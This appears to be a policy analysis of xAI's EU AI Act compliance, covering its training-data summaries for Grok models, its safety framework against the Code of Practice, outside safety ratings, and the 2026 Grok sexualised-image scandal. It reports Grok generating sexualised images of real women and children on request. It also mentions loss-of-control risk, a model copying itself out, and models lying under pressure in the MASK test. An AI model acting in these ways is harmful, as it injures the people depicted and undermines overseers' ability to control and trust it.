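The last part of the form covers data processing, mainly how the provider respects rights reservations and removes illegal content. The summary is due by the day the model reaches the EU market. If the provider keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The AI Office can check whether the form is filled in correctly and can demand changes, but it does not check whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data.

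### The Grok 4.5 summary

xAI dated its summary for Grok 4.5 8 July 2026, six days before the model reached the EU market. It was apparently the company's first. xAI ticked the top size band for text, images, audio and video, and answered yes to every category of source. It also named its EU representative, a firm called EDSR in Tallinn.

The yes-or-no answers are complete. The written ones, in SpaceXAI's July version, are much thinner.

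| Item | xAI's answer | What the template also asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Data from "publicly available sources from the Internet" | Names and links |
| Licensed data | Yes, for text and images | Nothing more |
| Other private datasets | Yes, from a "diverse set of domains and contexts" | The nature of the content, and its languages |
| Crawled domains | Research repositories, patent databases, government sites, document-sharing platforms, community sites and regional portals | The domain names |
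| User data | Yes, from Grok and from other services, with a description of Grok only | A description of the other services |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from its own models, "including Grok" | Which models |

xAI's answer on public datasets looks like a misunderstanding or an evasion. The template defines public datasets as ready-made collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download, but xAI described the internet instead. It would have had no datasets to name only if none passed the 3 per cent threshold, which would require at least 34 datasets of similar size for each kind of data. That is possible, but xAI did not say it was the case.

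The template asks for the names of crawled domains, but xAI gave only kinds of sites, so a newspaper cannot tell from this answer whether xAI scraped its website. xAI may regard the list of names as a trade secret, since it is challenging California's disclosure law partly on that ground, as Sokhansanj describes. The European Commission, however, says it already considered trade secrets when it decided that the template should require the names.

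xAI's "No" to having signed the Code's commitments on rights reservations is easy to misread. Those commitments are in the copyright chapter, so the answer is correct and has no bearing on the safety and security chapter, which xAI did sign. Kieran Maynard, who keeps a dataset of these summaries, took the answer to mean that xAI had not signed the Code at all (Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). The mistake is understandable, because the form has no box for a company that signed one chapter.

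### Grok 4.6 and Grok Voice

On 12 August xAI issued a second version of the document, still titled as a summary for Grok 4.5, to cover Grok 4.6 as well. SpaceXAI's revision is somewhat more informative:

- It identifies X as the source of the social media posts, images and videos, and as one of the services that may be among the most-crawled domains. X is the only such domain it names.
- It names Grok 4.3 as one of the models that generated synthetic data.
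- It adds that xAI follows instructions not to train on crawled web content, though it still names no opt-out protocol.
- It discloses that xAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal" when deciding which websites to exclude.

The piracy list partly fills a gap in what xAI had published about lawful access. xAI's use of the list resembles the copyright chapter's commitment to exclude persistent infringers, and xAI describes the excluded sites in similar words. But xAI relies on an American list instead of European findings and does not promise to exclude every site on the list.

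In July xAI gave photographs as an example of the images it trained on, but it left them out in August. It presumably still uses them, since people post many photographs on X.

In the mandatory summary, xAI says only that the new training data for Grok 4.6 "included" the anonymised Cursor records, which is much less than it disclosed in the model card. The summary also does not name Grok 4.5 as a source of synthetic data, although xAI names it in the model card and the summary template calls for the names of models already on the market.

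Between the two versions, xAI published a summary for a speech model, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) names four public datasets: Common Voice, LibriSpeech, VoxPopuli and Fleurs. xAI can evidently fill in this field when it wants to, although naming these well-known research collections gives rivals little useful information.

The public datasets that xAI listed may also account for very little of the training data. xAI puts LibriSpeech at about 1,000 hours. If it listed LibriSpeech because the dataset passed the threshold of 3 per cent of all public audio data, then the public audio datasets totalled less than about 33,000 hours. The model trained on more than a million hours of audio, so about 97 per cent would have come from elsewhere, such as crawling, private datasets and users. This estimate doesn't hold if xAI listed LibriSpeech without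 applying the threshold. xAI again described the crawled domains only by type.

xAI also answered that it did not train Grok Voice on user data from its other services, although it lists posts and videos from X among the training content. It may count public posts as crawled data. The template, however, puts data that a provider collects through its own social media platforms under user data.

### Did earlier Grok models need a summary?

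The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and xAI apparently published none for eleven months. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz named xAI, OpenAI and Google as companies that had failed to publish the required summary, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. They suspected that developers were taking advantage of the year in which the Commission could not yet enforce the rule.

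During those months xAI released Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and, judging by its number, Grok 4.3. On a plain reading, each needed a summary on the day it reached the EU market, unless xAI can treat it as an update of Grok 4 and keep the August 2027 deadline. The Commission's notice partly supports this treatment, because under it, a provider that trains its own model further is to update the existing summary, and Grok 4 does not have one yet.

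The Grok 4.5 summary is consistent with this theory. xAI entered "Not applicable" in the template's field for modifications of an earlier model, so it treated Grok 4.5 as new. But the timing is explained just as well by the Commission's enforcement powers, which were due to begin 25 days later. Maynard argues more generally that which companies have filed depends mostly on who has released a new model recently, and is a poor guide to who is more transparent.

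The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, lists 46 models that the researchers think need a summary but for which they could not find one. Several are point releases like xAI's, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. No Grok model is on the list, but the Lab calls its analysis preliminary, so this does not establish that xAI met the requirement. Grok 4.7, which came out in September, is on neither the Lab's list of missing summaries nor its list of published ones.

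### How the AI Accountability Lab grades summaries

The Lab's method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partial and 0 if insufficient, and a second evaluator checks the result. Important questions carry more weight.

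The Lab combines the scores into two grades, transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness covers how easy the document is to obtain and how well its intended readers can understand and act on it. The Lab averages the scores within each section of the summary, then across the sections, and converts the two results into letters from A+ to F.

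In January 2026 the researchers found only five summaries to test this on, counting a Microsoft document not labelled as one. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. By 2 December the Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64.

| Model | Chapters its provider signed | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
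| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Safety and security | C | C |
| Grok Voice Think Fast (xAI) | Safety and security | C+ | C |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | All three | C+ | C |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | All three | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | All three | C | D+ |
| MAI Code 1 Flash (Microsoft) | All three | C+ | C |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Vision (Microsoft) | All three | C+ | D |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | None | C | D+ |

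Most other Claude models have the same grades as Claude Opus 5, so Grok 4.5 matches them on transparency and scores slightly higher on usefulness. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4.5 on transparency but lower on usefulness.

The large developers all get mediocre grades, whether or not they signed the whole Code. This is decent evidence against the idea that full signatories publish good summaries and xAI publishes a bad one. The result is roughly what one would expect, because no chapter of the Code covers the summary.

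The summaries are poor evidence that xAI is more open than OpenAI or Anthropic. The differences are small, and the summaries for Microsoft's two models in the table differ more in usefulness than those for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5. There are also only two graded summaries from xAI, and there is no other company that signed only one chapter to compare it with. This evidence can't show what xAI would have written if it had signed all three chapters.

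A C is not a legal verdict either. The Lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more, so xAI could lose marks for leaving optional comment boxes blank. The evaluators also skip questions that don't apply. This helps a company like Bria, which trained its image model only on licensed data and had little to disclose. The evaluators work from the published document, so they cannot check whether xAI used the sources it ticked. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method with rightsholders, providers or regulators.

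Signing does change the meaning of the answer on rights reservations. When a full signatory ticks "Yes", a rightsholder can look up the company's commitments in the copyright chapter, including that its crawlers will follow robots.txt. Because xAI answered "No", a rightsholder has only what xAI writes below that answer to go on.

### Complaints about the template

Some of the vagueness in xAI's summary comes from the form. Maynard points out that the top size band has no upper limit. The middle band covers one billion to 10 trillion tokens. In his July 2026 comparison of eleven entries, six were in the top band for text and none were in the lowest. Grok 4.5 shared the top band with SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. Grok 4.5's family has 1.5 trillion, about 500 times as many.

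The answers differ more on the questions about sources. xAI, OpenAI and Meta answered yes for every category, while Apertus used only public datasets and Bria only licensed ones. Google, which signed the full code, answered only three of the six source questions that Maynard compared, so xAI's form was more complete on this point.

Creators' groups wanted much more disclosure. The European Federation of Journalists criticises the Commission in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors*, and Maynard reports that a coalition of 38 creator and rightsholder organisations thinks the rules give their members too little information to exercise their rights. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting the categories of data sources that Open Future proposed, but criticises it for replacing exact figures for the size and composition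 of datasets with broad ranges. The Irish Law Society Gazette's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* objects that someone who wants to identify and license a specific work may not find what they need.

The Commission's restraint is defensible. The Act requires a "summary", which its recitals describe as "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, agrees that transparency is needed to resolve disputes over training data, but warns against using the template to demand "overly detailed information".

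Much of the frustration would go away if companies completed the form as it stands. A newspaper that was among the larger sources could quickly find its own address in the list of the top 10 per cent of domains. The notice also recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a site that is not on the list, but xAI does not offer this in any of its summaries.

xAI is not unusual here. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that used Common Crawl, the public web archive, had not given the version, without which outsiders can't work out which pages it contained. The average grades at that point were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and the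 Lab accused most providers of box-ticking.

The Lab singled out xAI for not mentioning child sexual abuse material in its answer on illegal content, although the template names this material as a main concern. The answer's general wording would cover such material, so the omission does not show that xAI fails to remove it. Still, xAI could easily have mentioned it explicitly.

### The dispute over thin summaries

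On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Euractiv published an article headlined "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", which the Lab cites. Later that month, Euractiv reported that many AI labs had provided little information about their training data, and some had provided none.

xAI had published summaries for its newest models by the time the Commission sent out its copyright requests that month. It could still have counted as a company with a missing form if the Commission believes that Grok 4.1 or another release from the previous year needed one. But the Commission chose the recipients for missing forms and unanswered questions, not for vague forms, so the requests may have missed the most common fault in the summaries. The AI Office can still pursue it, because it has the power to check whether each field is filled in properly.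 If it decides that descriptions of sites are not enough, xAI will have to produce the names, and so will OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

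## What xAI took on in the safety and security chapter and what it has done

xAI made detailed promises under the Code on safety and security, but not on copyright. Samwald and colleagues wrote the 40-page safety and security chapter, and its ten commitments cover a model from development until the company retires it.

### The ten commitments as one process

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework (Commitment 1) that describes how it will find, measure and limit systemic risks and how it will decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model reaches the EU market, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval, and review it at least once a year. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

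The company then identifies the risks of the particular model (Commitment 2). Part of this is open-ended. The company lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and works out which of them are systemic. But every signatory must assess four risks, whatever else it finds:

- **Weapons:** the model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, or cause such an accident.
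- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the company studies the literature and past incidents, tests the model, works through scenarios, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be (Commitment 3). It continues to monitor the model after release. It also gives independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and promises not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules and publish their findings.

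Under Commitment 4, the company then decides whether to go ahead with a model. It defines "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model can guide a biology student through laboratory work that normally takes an expert. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company decides where the next danger level begins before it builds a model that reaches it. The company adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and assesses it again.

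The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them (Commitment 5). For security, the company states which attackers it means to keep out (Commitment 6). These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out.

Before release, the company explains all this to the AI Office in a model report (Commitment 7). It also assigns responsibility for the risks to particular people and gives them enough staff, money and computing power (Commitment 8). If something goes badly wrong, it reports the incident (Commitment 9). The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

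| Kind of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It also keeps records for ten years and publishes summaries of its framework and model reports (Commitment 10).

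### The chapter has transparency duties of its own

xAI declined the transparency chapter, but it still promised to tell the AI Office a great deal. A model report covers the model's architecture, its training method and data, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation starts). The company justifies its decision to release the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

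The AI Office receives all this by the time the model goes on the EU market, with a possible delay of 15 business days. It doesn't have to request it, whereas it does have to request ordinary technical documentation. The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

Signatories make a much weaker promise to the public. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would help people get around the safeguards. Most of the evidence about whether xAI keeps its commitments is therefore in the AI Office's files, while outsiders have xAI's published frameworks and model cards.

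### From numbers to procedures

xAI had begun writing a framework before the Code existed in its final form. In xAI's draft framework of February 2025, the company left its thresholds as placeholders. For a test of practical virology, it entered "X% (e.g. 15%)" and noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent and the best language model 35.4.

xAI finished its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August 2025, three weeks after it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. In December it issued a revised version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), to comply with California's SB 53. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, is the first version that refers to the Code. The company does not appear to have published a later version.

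| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI law or code cited | None | California's SB 53 | The Code's safety and security chapter |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | The same | The Code's four |
| Scale of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | None |
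| Limit on dishonesty in the MASK test | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | None |
| Tests named | Six | Six | None |
| Protection for employees who report concerns | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

In the June text, xAI refers several times to whether a model has reached "a threshold", but gives no numerical threshold for any risk. It also removed the list of critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and the names of outside organisations that had helped it identify those steps, including RAND and SecureBio.

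The dropped limits were not very good. MASK measures honesty by comparing what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. Under xAI's limit, a model could knowingly lie in 49 per cent of cases and still qualify for release. The other limit was stricter, but if a model answered exactly 1 in 20 restricted questions, a person who tried 20 unrelated ones would still have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20).

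*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published in 2025 soon after the August version, objected more fundamentally that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that tells a flattering lie under pressure would not necessarily resist shutdown, and an honest model could still be dangerous. The critic called both thresholds nearly meaningless and complained that xAI had not disclosed whether its model met the limit on restricted questions. xAI also seems to have exempted agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software by itself, from the MASK limit, although the framework contains no such exception.

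Neither the 1-in-20 limit nor the MASK limit would have satisfied the Code, because the chapter requires tiers based on a model's capabilities. The 1-in-20 limit measured how well xAI's safeguards worked, and the MASK limit measured a tendency to lie. Still, anyone with access to the test results could have checked whether xAI had kept to those limits, which isn't possible with the June text.

xAI had not stopped measuring honesty. In its April 2026 model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reported on a modified version of MASK and explained that during training it used a language model to judge harmful behaviour and lowered the reward accordingly. So the company had results to compare with a limit, but two months later it no longer published one.

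### The June framework against the commitments

| Commitment | What xAI wrote in June 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | A full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations after events such as an updated release | Partial: no changelog, and no forecast of when a model will reach the next risk tier |
| 2. Identifying risks | The Code's four risks, plus a process for finding others | Good on paper |
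| 3. Analysing risks | The Code's five steps, almost word for word | Good, except for outside evaluators |
| 4. Accepting risks | Release only if the risks are acceptable, with "risk tiers" and safety margins | Promised: no tier defined |
| 5. Safety measures | Training to refuse harmful requests, system prompts and filters | Good for weapons and cyberattacks, nothing specific on manipulation |
| 6. Security | Encryption, access controls and monitoring, with a "Security Goal" to follow | Partial: the goal itself is not stated |
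| 7. Model reports | Documentation of results | No mention of reports to the AI Office |
| 8. Responsibility | "Risk owners" for each identified risk | Partial |
| 9. Incidents | Investigation, and reports to authorities within legal deadlines | Good in outline |
| 10. Records and summaries | Documentation of results, and the published framework itself | Partial |

xAI plainly wrote this version with the chapter open on the desk. It borrowed the order of the steps and much of the wording, down to "lay interviews" and "model organisms" as research methods. That is not a fault in itself. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released a sample framework based mainly on the chapter, with no copyright restrictions, for developers to adapt. But METR left placeholders where a company has to supply its own content, and xAI's text is thinnest in the same kind of place.

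The timing suggests that xAI took the procedural rules seriously. Grok 4.5 reached the EU market exactly two weeks after the framework took effect, which is the minimum gap under Commitment 1. This rule might explain why Europeans got the model six days after Americans, though it could also be a coincidence.

The undefined tiers are the most serious gap because the decision to release a model depends on them. The change in xAI's account of cyber risk makes this clearer. In 2025 it reported that outside assessors had found its models less capable at hacking than a human professional. In June 2026 it wrote that frontier models can already provide "meaningful uplift" for finding weaknesses, developing exploits and running attacks. xAI does not specify in the framework how much uplift it would tolerate before holding back a model.

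xAI may have defined the tiers in a fuller version for the AI Office, since the chapter allows the public one to be a summary. That would be compatible with everything xAI has published. Secrecy is a poor explanation for removing the old limits, though, because they had been public for ten months and a figure such as 1 in 20 gives little help to an attacker.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, doubts that access to such documents is enough. Companies decide for themselves what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena argues that nobody holds them accountable for these choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Commitment 4 already does part of this by requiring signatories to justify their criteria, not just list them. xAI's justification is either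 confidential or missing.

xAI's current framework does little more than name harmful manipulation as a risk. In it, xAI explains separately how it addresses weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, but not manipulation. The two earlier versions did not cover manipulation, so for eleven months after xAI announced it would sign, its public framework omitted one of the four risks every signatory must assess. During that time the company released Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

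The June text also contains no commitment to have independent evaluators assess each model. Under the chapter, xAI may skip this only if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exception requires benchmark scores no higher than the older model's, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. It would be hard to use for a flagship release such as Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) says the company promoted as better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in some areas. xAI used third parties for cyber tests in 2025, so it may still do so.

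A yearly full assessment is also too infrequent for the chapter, which requires one before each new model goes on the EU market and normally every six months for the most capable models. xAI writes that it completes its evaluations before a public release, which meets part of this requirement.

The security section is better than it first appears. xAI lists the kinds of attackers it considers, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. Including state-sponsored groups goes beyond the chapter's minimum. In December, xAI had claimed to protect its models only from "a motivated non-state actor". But the list doesn't show that xAI can keep these attackers out, and the company no longer states what its defences can withstand.

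The gap in responsibility is easier to judge because the Commission has published guidance on it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which involves four jobs: overseeing the company's risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The company has to describe in its framework who does each. xAI has "risk owners", who also watch for incidents, and refers to compliance reviews. It does not identify a board committee that oversees them or anyone outside product development who checks their work.

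Both 2025 versions of xAI's framework let employees report breaches anonymously and promised them protection from retaliation. The June version mentions only "employee escalation" as one way to learn of incidents. Leaving out non-retaliation does not necessarily break the Code, because the chapter treats it as an example of a healthy risk culture, and EU whistleblower law still applies. But it is odd to drop a safeguard that xAI already had and that the Code recommends.

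### How outsiders have rated xAI's safety work

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For FLI's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a panel of AI academics and governance experts examined public material and the survey answers that five of the eight companies returned, according to Fortune (2025). For FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). The scores use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.

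| Category | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | D |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider retreat, in which the largest companies weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful. xAI's score fell a long way even so, and the image scandal came between the two editions.

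The D that xAI received for safety frameworks in FLI's July index probably does not reflect its newest framework. FLI published the index about a week after the June framework took effect, which would have left the panel almost no time to read and grade it. If so, the D is for the December version, which still had numbers, and it would be wrong to cite it as a judgment of xAI's attempt to follow the Code.

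FLI also grades companies on its own criteria, such as their plans for controlling superintelligence, where no company scored above a D+. Its grades do not match the Commission's list of signatories either. Mistral signed the whole Code and got an F for its safety framework, while Meta signed none of it and got a C-. The index does compare companies by one method, and by that method xAI's published safety work was well behind that of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on both dates.

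xAI received an F for current harms in both editions. The grade concerns how its products behave now, and xAI received the December one before the events that tested that behavior most severely.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could attach a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexual pose. Grok often complied, and the images appeared publicly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images of women and children within days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images among them at 23,000 or more.

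Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in mid-January, the first countries to do so (bluewin, *EU investigates Musk's X over sexualized AI images*). X then introduced safeguards against the digital "stripping" of real people (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026).

The problem extended beyond those weeks and beyond adults' accounts. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, assessed Grok in January and found that teenagers could easily reach features built for adults, including companions designed for erotic roleplay. Even with "Kids Mode" on, Grok used sexually violent language and gave detailed explanations of dangerous ideas.

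### Why the Commission used the Digital Services Act

On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two main questions: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing functions that would greatly change the platform's risks.

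*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that the case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require the largest platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks. "Systemic risk" has a broader meaning in the DSA than in the AI Act. It includes the spread of illegal content through a very large platform, whether an advanced model or a crude one produced the content.

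The DSA was also the law the Commission could enforce then, because its powers over xAI under the AI Act began only in August 2026, seven months after the scandal.

Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. X had described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated the risk of it spreading on the platform as low. Vergnolle concludes from the corporate and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer leave an integrated chatbot out of its reports.

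The investigation was still open as of 3 December 2026. Opening a case does not prove an infringement. The Commission had earlier described switching Grok off in the EU as a last resort.

### Whether the chapter's duties applied

The DSA case is against X, while xAI made its promises under the Code as the maker of the model. One of those promises, which comes close to describing what happened, requires signatories to draw on a set of examples that includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images when they list possible risks. xAI therefore had to consider both, at least for any model the chapter covers.

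xAI did not necessarily have to treat the images as a systemic risk, because a systemic risk has to come specifically from the most advanced capabilities. Undressing someone in a photograph does not take one of the world's most capable models, since specialised "nudify" apps do it too. Although the images clearly spread at scale, xAI could reasonably argue that the harm came from weak safeguards and Grok's place on a huge social network, not from advanced capabilities.

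The chapter also may not cover the program that draws Grok's pictures, which could be a separate, smaller model below the 10^25 threshold. Even so, signatories have to consider how they build a model into other software, and the chapter lists access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk. If Grok's main language model received the requests on X and passed them to an image generator, xAI should have considered the two together.

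The duty to report serious incidents fits better. It covers serious harm to a person's mental health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and the measure that sets the deadlines does not require that only an advanced model could have caused the harm. A child whose classmates can see a sexual image of her is likely to suffer serious mental harm. On that reading, if a covered model was involved, xAI had 15 days to submit an initial report after it learned or reasonably suspected that Grok had caused such harm. It must have known by mid-January, when two governments blocked Grok, so the report was due by about the end of the month.

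It is not publicly known whether xAI sent a report. The AI Office receives such reports in confidence, so the lack of public information does not prove that xAI failed to send one. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to both the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required a report in that case but may not in similar future ones. The scope of the reporting duty is therefore uncertain even for events that fit the Code's four named risks.

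In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI wrote that Grok's presence on X helped it manage risk because it was monitoring public interactions and "rapidly responding" to problems. Users were making the images publicly on X at about that time. This is fairly strong evidence that the monitoring did not work as described for this kind of harm, though the framework concerned weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and xAI may have been monitoring mainly for those.

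Staffing may be part of the reason. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year, or roughly 30 to 40 million per team member. Commitment 8 requires resources appropriate to a model's systemic risks, and a team of that size would be hard to defend even if it had worked only on the four risks that every signatory must assess.

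A ban on AI nudification tools has applied in the EU since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that more rules are the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce existing ones. The ban makes it less important for xAI whether intimate images count as a systemic risk, but xAI still has a duty to consider them.

xAI's next framework was an opportunity to show that it had done so. Under the Code, a serious incident that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable should lead a company to reassess its framework. xAI issued the June version five months after the Commission opened its case, and in it acknowledged that harms may affect fundamental rights and that it may identify risks beyond the main four. It did not mention intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

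## How observers have read the decision

Few named people have commented on xAI's choice. The Commission has said little beyond the sentence about xAI on its list of signatories. MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025) reported that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who lead the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", but they said this two weeks before xAI decided. No drafter of the Code, member of the Parliament or rightsholders' group appears to have published a view on why xAI signed only one chapter.

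Reporters who summarised the decision in a line or two described it differently. The Decoder wrote that xAI had "reluctantly agreed" to support the Code. Stieffatre wrote in a headline that xAI and Google would both adhere with "strong reservations", although Google had agreed to three chapters and xAI to one. Bertuzzi opened his report by naming xAI alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as developers that had "signed on", without qualification. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, did the same in a talk that August (Campos 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*).

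Four explanations of the decision are worth testing. They are compatible with one another, and each predicts something about xAI's behaviour or the Commission's.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| xAI sincerely ranks severe risks above other concerns | It accepts laws on catastrophic risk, resists other AI laws, and works hard on safety |
| It signed up to what it already did and avoided scrutiny of its training data | Its earlier practice was close to the safety chapter, and it resists disclosing data elsewhere |
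| It wanted legal certainty where compliance is hardest to prove | It follows the safety chapter closely by the time fines become possible |
| The Commission partly won over a critic | xAI would otherwise have signed nothing, and the AI Office learns more about its models |

### Musk's record on AI regulation

Musk called for AI regulation long before xAI existed. In 2017 he told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In August 2024 he wrote on X that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed.

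California's SB 1047 resembled the chapter xAI later signed. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents to the state. It did not cover copyright or training-data disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month he signed AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is now fighting in court.

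xAI has treated later laws in much the same way. It sued over AB 2013 and over Colorado's AI Act, which is mainly about discrimination by automated systems. It is not known to have challenged SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks, and it rewrote its safety framework to comply with it. This is the best evidence that xAI really does distinguish severe risks from other subjects. In September 2026 it also joined a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But Meta joined too, so the accord doesn't help to explain why the two companies made different choices in Europe.

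Statements of support are weak evidence of a company's priorities, though. By its own account, xAI began collecting training data in March and April 2023, just as Musk was backing an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. This did not breach the letter, since xAI had nothing close to GPT-4. Grok's safety team also reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, fewer than one would expect at a company that put severe risks first.

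Campos believes people inside xAI are so "laser focused on scaling" that safety work happens at the last minute or not at all, even though they do not oppose safety in principle. If so, Musk's support for SB 1047 may have been sincere but still a poor guide to how much xAI would do, because testing a model for catastrophic risks takes months of work that agreeing to rules does not.

### Familiar work and private data

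A more cynical explanation is that xAI picked the chapter that required the least change and avoided the two that concern its data. No named commentator seems to have argued this in full. *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, comes closest. It calls compliance with the transparency and safety chapters "easy", because advanced models can fill in their own forms and developers already run safety checks. It treats copyright as the real obstacle, and argues that a subtle weakening of the copyright rules won over most large developers "except Meta and xAI".

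This reading explains why xAI refused the copyright chapter but not why it refused the transparency chapter. If documentation is easy and copyright was the only obstacle, xAI could have signed the transparency chapter too.

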